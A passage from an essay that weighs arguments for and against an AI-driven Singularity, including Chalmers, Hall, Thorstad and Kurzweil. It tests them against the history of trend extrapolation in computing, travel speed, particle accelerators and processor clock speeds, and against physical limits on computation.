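Walsh considers this one of the strongest arguments against a Singularity. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning had made machines much better at recognising speech and objects, but that people had made every improvement to deep learning itself. That is less true now. Ord lists cases in which AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. Yampolskiy answered Walsh by citing Chalmers's induction, but this doesn't help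 much because the induction assumes the proportionality thesis, which Walsh's argument gives us reason to doubt.

Chalmers has a second version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires a capacity *G*, such as programming ability, where systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more. It also requires that a large enough rise in *G* raises *H*, a capacity people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Programming is a much better candidate for *G* than chess. Chalmers regards it as an open question whether *H* would rise too.

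In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers repeats a parallel argument that a teacher offered him after a talk. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better at teaching than anyone alive. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which hardly anyone expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may inevitably bring diminishing returns. He thinks defenders of the original argument can say that designing AI differs in these respects, but someone has to show that it does.

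The gains must also not shrink too quickly. Chalmers considers the possibility that they halve with each generation, as in Walsh's example. If the first gain is 10%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Someone extrapolating this series generation by generation would never find a stop, but would be wrong to conclude that the technology can improve without limit.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers on these grounds. Chalmers replied that each system in his series exceeds the last by at least δ, by definition, so a series whose gains shrink below δ doesn't qualify. This is correct, but it leaves open whether systems that meet the definition will keep appearing. Chalmers accepts that people can question this, calls the proportionality thesis the key issue, and says he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

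### Can a mind that builds its equal improve without limit?

If people build a machine exactly as intelligent as they are, the machine could build another at the same level. J. Storrs Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI* that this doesn't mean either the people or the machine could keep building better ones. He uses "universality" for a level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and asks whether such a level exists and whether people have reached it.

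Much of the evidence against universality comes from learners that stopped progressing. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never create a chimp-level AI. Two learning programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, appeared to work well at first but then stopped making progress. A more theoretical argument is that, to learn quickly, a system has to start with strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions restrict what it can learn.

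On the other side, Hall notes that evolution might have been expected to stop advancing with single-celled life, but it didn't. He also cites Solomonoff's mathematical result about an ideal prediction method that finds every regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry out this method, but nothing seems to prevent closer and closer approximations. Hall takes this to rule out any theorem that all learning machines must stop improving at some fixed level.

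Hall finds an argument from science most compelling. A single researcher has a limited memory and lifespan and can get stuck in one way of thinking, but the scientific community escapes these limits, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, so he concludes that universality is possible.

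But this is also an inference from not having found a stop, and its evidence comes from a few centuries in which the number of scientists also grew enormously. Even if there is no limit to what scientists can learn, each discovery might take longer than the one before. Hall expected any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined, because it would need a community of machines as capable as research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction looks wrong now that AI systems help write the code for their successors.

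### How much an unsuccessful search is worth

The value of finding no stop depends on how likely the forecaster was to notice one. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a hard stop within the next ten generations. If they understand the technology well enough to have a 90% chance of spotting one if it exists, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9%. If they have only a 20% chance of spotting it, the probability falls only to 44%, so the search provides very little evidence against a stop.

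Machining accuracy is close to the first case, since engineers know the size of atoms and can compare it with the next target. Intelligence is closer to the second. Ord notes that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it, so it is hard to say what an obstacle would look like. A stop is also harder to notice the further ahead it lies, because engineers may know the next generation in detail but have almost no idea how the tenth would work.

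A technology can also fail to arrive even when nothing makes it impossible. Walsh quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who lists domed cities, jet-pack commuting, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars among the futuristic ideas from his childhood that never arrived. A forecaster who looked for a physical law against mile-high buildings and found none would still have been wrong to expect them.

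Finding a real stop is more informative than finding none, but only about the technology that has it. That technology can stop improving without ruling out a Singularity, as long as some other route stays open. Chalmers doubts that a single extendible method would lead all the way from AI to AI++, and expects more intelligent systems to find new methods. He compares improving a design by small steps to climbing a hill, and adds that a designer who sees a promising area some distance away can leap to it. To rule out a Singularity, a stop would therefore have to block every way of performing the same function.

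Of the two conditions for a finite-time singularity, a search for stops provides no evidence that generation times have a finite sum, and it can't establish unlimited gains either, as the series that never adds up to more than 21% shows. The possible findings therefore differ greatly in what they imply:

| Finding | What it implies about a Singularity |
|---|---|
| A law of nature blocks every way of performing the function, only a few generations ahead | Strong evidence against one that depends on this function |
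| Something blocks one technology | That technology will stop, but another may take over, perhaps after a delay |
| Each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before | Evidence against, if the pattern lasts, because the total has a ceiling |
| The forecaster can't describe the next generation | Almost nothing |
| No stop in a technology that people understand well | Generations will probably continue, though not necessarily faster |
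| Each generation builds the next one faster, and the gains don't shrink | Evidence for one, over the range that someone has measured |

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the assumption about growth. In the hypothesis he criticises, the intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate, and keeps doing so until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt:

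- Such growth would be extraordinary, so it takes extraordinary evidence to make it credible.
- Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. A better angler still faces the same pond, so handing the work to machines doesn't remove the problem.
- A single bottleneck, a part of the work that doesn't speed up, can hold back everything else. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time disappears and the rest stays the same, the algorithm is only ten times as fast.
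- Improvement eventually runs into finite resources and physical laws.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The last of these is partly a matter of measurement. Thorstad cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The linear gains in chess and Go may only reflect the logarithmic rating scale, but those in weather prediction are harder to explain this way.

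Thorstad mainly argues that defenders of the hypothesis haven't supported their assumption of sustained growth. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad calls this evidence "local rather than global" because it comes from one moment early in the history of computing, when plenty of easy discoveries remained. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. Even the restricted version of Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold for dozens of generations, and the Turing example covers only one.

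Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a working paper, then "undersupported" in the published version, which has the same title. "Undersupported" fits his argument better because most of his points are reasons to expect a slowdown, and none identifies a hard stop at a particular level.

### Can progress speed up while ideas get harder to find?

The best reply to Thorstad is that, although each improvement is harder than the last, the extra work done by AI may more than make up for the difficulty, as in Jones's model of research. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument. Suppose each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AI does per year. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the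 first takes two years, infinitely many would take eight years in total. If each doubling instead took 2.5 times as much research as the one before, each would take longer than the last.

The same arithmetic applies to Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom supposes that roughly constant design effort has doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. If machines then supply the effort, and supply more of it as they improve, the growth rate is proportional to the square of capability, which produces a singularity in finite time. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, because the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But if capacity doubled every two years, each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the last. If every doubling of chip capacity also doubled the research machines could do,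 progress would still accelerate.

Thorstad's other, more damaging answer to Bostrom is that doubling chip capacity has not doubled intelligence. If doubling capacity adds only a few per cent to the research that machines can do, the loop slows down. The dispute therefore depends on how much useful research each generation adds compared with how much more the next one needs.

Commenters on Riley Harris's summary of the paper had a similar argument. One applied it to the whole economy, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and that the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad treated diminishing returns only as a reason to demand a strong argument from the other side, never as a decisive obstacle. Another commenter asked what evidence would satisfy Thorstad, short of an intelligence explosion. A reasonable answer would be a run of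 generations in which AI did a growing share of the research and each generation arrived sooner without a smaller gain. This would still be local evidence, but it would come from the relevant part of the curve, where AI is increasingly doing the research.

### Growth that stops short of infinity

Thorstad argues against a strong claim, and much weaker claims would still matter if they were true. He gives a doubling of intelligence every two years as an example of growth that is often too slow to count as an explosion, but it would still be an enormous change within one working life. A commenter on Harris's summary would define the singularity hypothesis as the economy growing more than tenfold within a decade. That is about 26% a year, and it doesn't require infinite growth or machines as far above people as people are above mice.

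Another exchange, below the Effective Altruism Forum post, was about how long the growth would have to last. One participant thought a few days of explosive growth might be enough. Another replied that short-lived acceleration produces something like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The first participant answered that the break would come when people were no longer the most intelligent agents in the world, regardless of the growth rate afterwards. On this view, a ceiling just above the human level could prevent AI++ and still leave people unable to predict the future.

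Other assessments also separate the extreme case from the milder one. According to the abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. In an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord similarly says that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't rule one out.

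Machines could also become far more capable by working faster, without thinking any better. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years with hundreds of geniuses. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so 28 doublings of speed would be more than enough for a group of human-level minds to do the project's work in one second, if all of that work were thinking. But the project also had to build factories and test a bomb, and faster minds would still have had to wait for both.

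## How have past extrapolations of single technologies turned out?

Computing has the best record. In 2001 Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, after inflation. The machines belonged to five successive technologies:

- electromechanical calculators, such as the punched-card machines of the 1890 US census
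- machines made of relays, the electrically operated switches of telephone exchanges
- vacuum tubes, as in the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS
- separate transistors, as in the machines behind the first space launches
- integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip

The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil explained this by a "law of accelerating returns", in which people use the products of one stage of progress to create the next, and success attracts more money, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over when the old one stalls. At the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he gave the example of the vacuum tube, which engineers kept shrinking until they could shrink it no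 further. Then the transistor, a different kind of device, arrived.

Computing has continued to get exponentially cheaper since 2001, but the rate of improvement has stopped accelerating. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. They found that calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. That pace produces a thousandfold improvement over 25 years, compared with 33-millionfold if the figure doubled every year. Kurzweil expected the doublings to come even faster than that. AI chips have improved more than a thousandfold by using less precise numbers, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

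Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide, and another technology to continue the growth in computing power. Chipmakers were still fitting more transistors on chips after 2019, and computers still run on silicon integrated circuits. No technology has had to replace integrated circuits, so the history since 2001 doesn't show whether one would.

Moore's law is also an unusual forecast because it helped bring about its own success. Nordmann (2008) points out in *Singular Simplicity* that the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on research to keep to it. Gordon Moore's 1965 version had the number of components doubling every year. In 1975 he changed that to every two years, and this revised version is the one people remember as having held for half a century.

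Kurzweil's choice of 49 "famous" machines is also a problem, because a machine often becomes famous by beating its rivals, and anyone choosing points afterwards can see which ones will make a smooth curve. The economist William Nordhaus assembled a separate record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He found that computing had improved at least 1.7-trillionfold over calculation by hand, which confirms the enormous growth. But he also found a sharp break around the Second World War, with slow progress before it and fast progress after. This differs from a steady acceleration through the century and gives much less reason to expect another speed-up.

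Kurzweil's charts of milestones since the Big Bang are weaker evidence. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who compiled the data for them, complains about how it was used. His fourteen lists were not independent, and one consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others, and counted all fifteen as independent sources.

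### Envelope curves

In the 1960s, forecasters were already drawing lines like Kurzweil's, which they called envelope curves. The American physicist and economist Robert Ayres was one of their main advocates. Hetman explains in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO, that the forecaster plots an S-curve for each technology that performs a given function, then draws a line that touches all the curves. The line can keep rising after every technology under it has levelled off. This keeps the forecaster from predicting that progress will stop merely because one technology is nearly exhausted.

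The drawback of extrapolating an envelope curve is that forecasters don't have to say what the next technology is, or whether anyone will build it. Hetman's chart of travel speed, which ends in 2000, runs from trains and cars through piston aircraft, jets and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets, and then to interplanetary and interstellar spacecraft. The United States tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground but cancelled the programme in 1973, and no nuclear rocket has flown. Hetman noticed that writers on the subject had been repeating the same examples of envelope curves for a decade, and doubted that the technique was making progress.

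Ayres (1987) later argued in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* that a new technology takes over when a breakthrough gets past a barrier that has held up progress, sometimes for decades. Research then yields large gains at first and smaller ones later, until the next barrier. For example, scientists in the seventeenth century knew that sailors needed a clock that would keep time on a moving ship. The solution was a spring-driven clock, but it was delayed by problems in another industry, steelmaking, where good spring steel was hard to produce before Benjamin Huntsman's crucible process of the 1740s. An envelope curve leaves out such delays because it assumes that each new technology overtakes the old one before the old one stops improving.

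Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, raises the more basic objection that a series of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which levels off at its own ceiling. Hetman expected the same in the long run. Kurzweil accepts that there are ceilings but thinks computing will reach them only long after the Singularity. They therefore disagree about how high the ceiling is, which is hard to estimate from the data until late in the curve. By Modis's calculation, an exponential is only 15% above the matching S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling.

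Modis tried to locate ceilings anyway, using what Kurzweil had called the "knee" of an exponential, the stage at which it begins to look explosive. Modis correctly objected that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. He then picked out knees by eye in the histories of world population, US oil production and Moore's law, placed them at between 3% and 28% of the ceiling, and concluded that any trend has less than a hundredfold growth left after its knee. This estimate is no more reliable than his choice of knees, which depends on the scale of the graph.

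The ceilings Modis predicted for specific dates have turned out too low. In 2012 he expected three more generations of Moore's law, which together would multiply transistor counts by less than eight. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion transistors, which implies a maximum of about 25 billion, but by 2022 the best chips had 114 billion. He also thought internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of Americans, and would stop for some time at 33% outside the US and the European Union. About three-quarters of the world's people now use it. Modis was right that growth in these technologies must slow, but he couldn't tell from the shape of the curves when it would.

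Others who forecast slowdowns have had similar trouble. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) came to doubt the exponential growth he had once defended, partly because power stations and engines had made most of their efficiency gains before 1970. He wrote that US economic growth was almost certainly slowing and could soon cease, but it has continued in the twenty years since. Wagenvoort (2026) writes in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that energy forecasters have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels, and that the standard ways of fitting S-curves are biased.

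Modis also checked one of his own forecasts in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. An exponential trend in "cosmic" milestones would have produced new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. His S-curve puts the next at around 2033. This test is weak because Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and someone who counted deep learning would get a different result.

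### The speed of travel

In May 1961 the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine published an essay in which he accused science-fiction writers of being too conservative. An anthology reprinted part of it as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. Stine plotted the fastest speed at which people had travelled, from walking at 4 miles an hour, through horses at 30 and a train at 128 in 1905, to aircraft at twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s. Each type of vehicle's top speed levelled off, but the next type was faster and improved more quickly. The combined curve bent upwards even on logarithmic paper, so top speed was growing faster than exponentially.

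The curve had already produced one good forecast. According to Stine, members of the US Air Force's research office drew it in 1953 and predicted that an unmanned vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957 and escape the Earth's gravity shortly afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe escaped the Earth in January 1959. Experts who relied on judgement did worse at first. The introduction to Stine's essay lists several timetables for human spaceflight, which we can now compare with the outcome.

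| Forecast | First person in space or orbit | First space station | First person on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, shortly after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
| *Look* magazine, early 1958 | 1970–80 | – | 1990s |
| Stine, about the same time | 1967 | 1970 | – |
| *Look* magazine, January 1960 | by end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–69 |
| What happened | 1961 | 1971 | 1969 |

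The 1960 timetable, which *Look* compiled from well-informed sources, was remarkably accurate. Engineers were already building the rockets by then, so the experts were describing the next generation or two of machines they understood.

Stine went much further, predicting that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" by 1982, when his curve became vertical, or perhaps sooner. He admitted that he had no idea how, but inferred from the curve that a major scientific breakthrough must be on its way. This reverses the generation-by-generation procedure, in which one works out what the next vehicle would be before deciding whether the line can continue.

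In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 came back from the Moon at about 24,800 miles an hour, and nobody has travelled appreciably faster since. The fastest crewed vehicle flying in 1982 was the Space Shuttle, at about 17,500 miles an hour. Airliner speeds levelled off sooner, and today's airliners are about as fast as the Boeing 707 of 1958. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used a lot of fuel per passenger, many countries did not allow its sonic boom over land, and nothing has replaced it.

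The mailing-list post *STINE* by Damien Broderick (1997), drawn from his book on the Singularity, gives two reasons why Stine's extrapolation failed. Stine's curve joined four or five unrelated histories, though the history of the horse has no effect on how fast rockets go. The curve also predicted speeds faster than light, which no vehicle can reach. Broderick puts the energy needed to bring a 100-ton ship to 99.99% of the speed of light at more than 220 million megatons of TNT. The standard formula gives about 150 million, which is still three million times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

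The top speed of human travel stopped rising in 1969 because the money and the reasons for going faster ran out. Physics doesn't explain the halt, since people were travelling at less than a twenty-thousandth of the speed of light. NASA received more than 4% of US federal spending at the height of the race to the Moon and about 1% a decade later. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that a trend becomes a poor guide when the forces behind it change substantially, and the main force behind this one had been competition with the Soviet Union.

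Combat aircraft also stopped getting faster long before physics required it. Hetman's report includes an S-curve for the speed of US combat aircraft with its ceiling at orbital velocity, 17,400 miles an hour, which is a sensible physical limit for an aircraft. The F-15, which entered service in 1976, reaches roughly a tenth of that speed, and the newer F-35 is slower because air forces came to care more about stealth, sensors and cost. In civil aviation, the 1966 Time essay *The Futurists* predicted that by 2000 ballistic rockets would take passengers anywhere on Earth in 40 minutes and subsonic planes for 1,000 people would already be old-fashioned. The largest airliner ever in service, the Airbus A380, could legally carry 853 people, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021 for lack of orders.

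Stine said that all his trend curves became vertical before 2000. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, reviewed several of them. According to the curves, one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces by 1981, and anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Population would outgrow the planet early in the twenty-first century, but birth rates were falling in many countries. A computer would have as many circuits as the brain, which Stine put at four billion, by 1970. This last prediction was the best of them, but single chips didn't pass four billion transistors until about 2012, four decades late.

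### The energy of particle accelerators

Accelerators bring subatomic particles to high energy so that physicists can study their collisions. In the 1950s the American physicist M. Stanley Livingston plotted the highest energy achieved against the date. The record rose about tenfold every six years, because new types of machine reached higher energies as older types levelled off.

The reasons for each change of type are well understood. A cyclotron keeps protons circling inside a magnet and pushes them with a voltage that alternates at a fixed rate. As the protons approach the speed of light, relativistic effects make them fall out of step with the voltage. The synchrocyclotron adjusts the rate to match, but it needs a solid magnet as wide as the largest orbit, which becomes enormous at high energies. The synchrotron replaces this magnet with a ring of smaller ones, and strong focusing keeps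 the beam narrow so that they can be smaller still. A collider makes two beams meet head-on, which wastes far less energy than firing one beam at a stationary target.

The table gives energies in GeV (billions of electronvolts). For colliders, it lists the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collision with a stationary proton, as is usual.

| Year | Machine | Type | Energy (GeV) |
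|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Berkeley 11-inch | Cyclotron | 0.0012 |
| 1948 | Berkeley 184-inch | Synchrocyclotron | 0.35 |
| 1954 | Bevatron, Berkeley | Synchrotron | 6.2 |
| 1959 | Proton Synchrotron, CERN | Synchrotron with strong focusing | 24 |
| 1986 | Tevatron, near Chicago | Collider | 1.7 million |
| 2022 | Large Hadron Collider, CERN | Collider | 99 million |

Between 1932 and 1986 the energy rose more than a billionfold, or almost exactly tenfold every six years. Anyone who had extended Livingston's line in the 1950s would have been right for another thirty years, despite a change of technology that was not part of the forecast. No envelope curve has had a better result. At the same pace, the energy would have risen a millionfold over the next 36 years, but it rose 57-fold.

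Even that figure overstates how much the recent machines improved, because the single-beam equivalent grows as the square of the collision energy, which increased less than eightfold.

Cost was the main cause of the slowdown. The energy of a proton ring depends on its size multiplied by the strength of its magnets, so once the magnets are as strong as engineers can make them, ten times the energy requires a ring ten times as long. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre ring in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion and the estimated total had risen above $11 billion. The collider would have reached about 850 million GeV on the scale in the table, above Livingston's line for the end of the 1990s. Physicists knew how to build the next generation, but the trend stopped because Congress would not pay for it. CERN's plans for a larger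 proton collider have it starting in the 2070s.

### The clock speed of processors

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 million steps a second (66 MHz) in 1993, and a Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in November 2004, so clock speed had doubled every two years. Another twenty years at that rate would have brought it to 3,900 GHz. The fastest processor Intel sold in 2024 reached 6.2 GHz, and only in short bursts.

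Heat was the obstacle to faster clock speeds. For decades, engineers who shrank a transistor could also lower its voltage, so a chip of a given size used about the same power even though its transistors switched faster. In the early 2000s they could not lower the voltage much further, because current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. After that, raising the clock speed made chips hotter. Intel abandoned its plan for a 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004 and began putting several processors on one chip instead.

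In 2001, the Intel executive Pat Gelsinger foresaw this by extending the trend in heat per unit of area a few generations ahead. He told a conference that chips would produce as much heat for their area as a nuclear reactor by 2005, a rocket nozzle by 2010 and the surface of the Sun by 2015. Gelsinger found the problem, which was not visible in the clock-speed trend alone, by asking what else would have to be true of chips fast enough to continue that trend.

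An earlier warning of the same kind was premature. The physicist Robert Keyes wrote in IEEE Spectrum (1969) that transistors and integrated circuits might have made computer logic a thousand times faster, but that heat would limit further gains to roughly another factor of ten. The fastest computer of that year ran at 36 MHz, which put his limit at about 360 MHz, and clock speed reached about ten times that before it stalled. Chipmakers had meanwhile switched to a type of circuit that used much less power. Keyes was right that heat would be the obstacle, but his estimate of the limit applied to the circuits of his day.

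Computing kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising. The 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors, about a thousandth as many as the best chips of 2022. To benefit, programmers had to divide work among many processors, which is easy for graphics and for training neural networks but hard for tasks whose steps must run in order. A forecaster would have found that progress nearly stopped when measured by clock speed but only slowed when measured by calculations per dollar.

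Brain–machine interfaces, a case Nordmann describes, got past an obstacle in a similar way. In 2002, people could use one to send a computer two bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that the interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that they were ignoring how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit. The forecast missed its date, but in 2023 a Stanford team reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had communicated at 62 words a minute, over a third of the speed of conversation, through electrodes in her brain that picked up her attempts to talk. The effort that Nordmann considered the critical limit was a limit of the earlier devices.

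### Systematic tests

A writer can easily choose individual histories that suit an argument. Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2013) tried to avoid this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* by collecting records of cost and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. They tested six formulas for predicting cost. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data before some past date and compared its predictions with what happened afterwards.

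A formula that the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 did best. It has cost falling by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was a close second. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, which makes their predictions the same.

Forecasts of cost based on production differ from those based on time when people stop buying a technology. If cost depends on production, it will then stop falling, however many years pass. Supersonic airliners would be an extreme example.

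Errors in the study grew with the distance of the forecast, and by more with each extra year. Farmer and François Lafond (2016) worked out how fast they should grow in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* In their model, the logarithm of cost changes every year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent, the forecaster has *m* years of data and the forecast reaches *τ* years ahead, the variance of the error is:

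*σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *σ* is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the average past rate, an error that is repeated in every year of the forecast. The second term dominates once the forecast covers more years than the data.

With 20 years of data and a typical shock of 10%, the typical error is a factor of about 1.5 for a forecast ten years ahead and about 3.8 for one fifty years ahead. Real shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger, and Farmer and Lafond allow for this. They checked the theory against past forecasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies. After they adjusted for how erratic each technology was, the errors followed the predicted pattern well.

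The best available tests show that simple extrapolation of cost has been useful over a decade or two. They also show that a forecast can be useful even when its uncertainty is large. If a cost falls by about 10% a year for fifty years, it ends up more than a hundred times lower, so a forecast that is off by a factor of four still correctly predicts a large fall.

However, the samples leave out most of what someone asking about a Singularity would need to know. A technology enters such a database only if people made it for long enough, and in large enough numbers, for someone to record its cost, so nuclear rockets and passenger rockets don't appear. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, so their results apply to technologies that a forecaster already knows to be improving. Both studies measure cost, while Stine's and Livingston's trend lines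 measured the best performance anyone had achieved, at any price. The random-walk model sets no limit on improvement, so the error formula doesn't include the chance that improvement will stop abruptly.

### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil is one of the few extrapolators to have published enough dated predictions for others to score. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He gave himself a score of 86%, which counts the entirely and essentially correct predictions.

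Other people have graded the predictions less generously. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the 2009 chapter into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reported that they judged roughly half to be right. When he did the same for the 2019 chapter, volunteers judged more than half to be plainly wrong. Farmer and Lafond's work would lead us to expect forecasts to get worse as they reach further ahead, as these did, although ten and twenty years are only two points.

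The forecasts failed for different reasons. Kurzweil expected $4,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain, as he estimated it, in 2019. It bought roughly one or two per cent of that, because the doubling time for computing power per dollar had stopped shrinking. He expected most text in 2009 to be dictated, but people kept typing even though speech recognition existed. He also expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019, but it was still under 80 in the United States, and cheaper computing had done little to raise it.

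A percentage score hides these differences by giving a safe prediction about portable computers the same weight as a bold one about ageing. It also depends on how the grader divides a paragraph into predictions and interprets its vaguer phrases. Nobody scored a comparison list, such as one written in 1999 by someone who expected steady, ordinary progress, so it is hard to say how much of Kurzweil's success came from his law.

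Kurzweil's two best-known dates are still to come. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted that an AI will match people at every task by 2029, and that people's effective intelligence will rise a billionfold by 2045, once they have merged with machines. The first prediction looks far less outlandish now than it did in 1999, even though many of his predictions for the years in between were wrong. Computing is the only technology in these histories to have sustained growth on the scale of the second prediction and kept growing.

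## How far away are the known physical and mathematical limits?

Even computing can't keep growing forever, and how much further it can grow depends on which limit it reaches first. Ord lists several limits that might stop an intelligence explosion, and they differ in what it would take to get past them.

| Ceiling on | Example | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn facts, and can lose a game that starts out unfair | Nothing |
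| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy | More matter and energy, which take a long time to reach |
| A type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | Another type of hardware |
| A type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same chips | Another type of algorithm |
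| Training data | Existing records leave out much that people never put into words | New data |

The ceilings on intelligence itself and on intelligence per unit of resource follow from logic and physics, so no inventor can remove them. The other ceilings apply only to a particular design or body of data. For example, processor clock speeds stalled at a ceiling on one type of hardware, but calculation kept getting cheaper. Ord adds that the process could stall before reaching any of these ceilings because of a weakness in the AI that began it. He criticises writers who assume that only the ceiling on intelligence itself would stop an explosion and therefore picture the result as all-knowing.

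Gathering more resources raises the limit only slowly. Spacecraft that spread out at a fixed speed reach a volume that grows as the cube of time, which is slower than exponential growth. After a thousand years of expansion, doubling the volume takes another 260 years, and the doubling after that takes about 330.

### The cost of erasing a bit

The nearest limit that comes from a law of physics concerns heat. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation in a computer must give off a minimum amount of it. The physicist Rolf Landauer later showed that this holds only for operations that lose information. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input. The operation AND outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the output doesn't reveal which pair it was. The missing information has to go somewhere,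 and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. For each lost bit the energy is at least:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Cooling the computer reduces the energy needed per bit, but the refrigerator uses up the energy saved unless the surroundings are also cold.

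Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, compares this limit with AI chips. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least eight bits, which the note rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, while chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³. That leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement, or between 21 and 22 doublings. If the guess of ten bits is wrong by a factor of four, the answer changes by only two doublings. Present chip designs would reach their own limit after improving about 200-fold.

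Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation with reversible operations, which erase nothing. Nobody has built a reversible computer that competes with ordinary ones, but a forecaster would still be wrong to treat Landauer's figure as the end of computing, because it limits only the usual design.

### A one-kilogram computer

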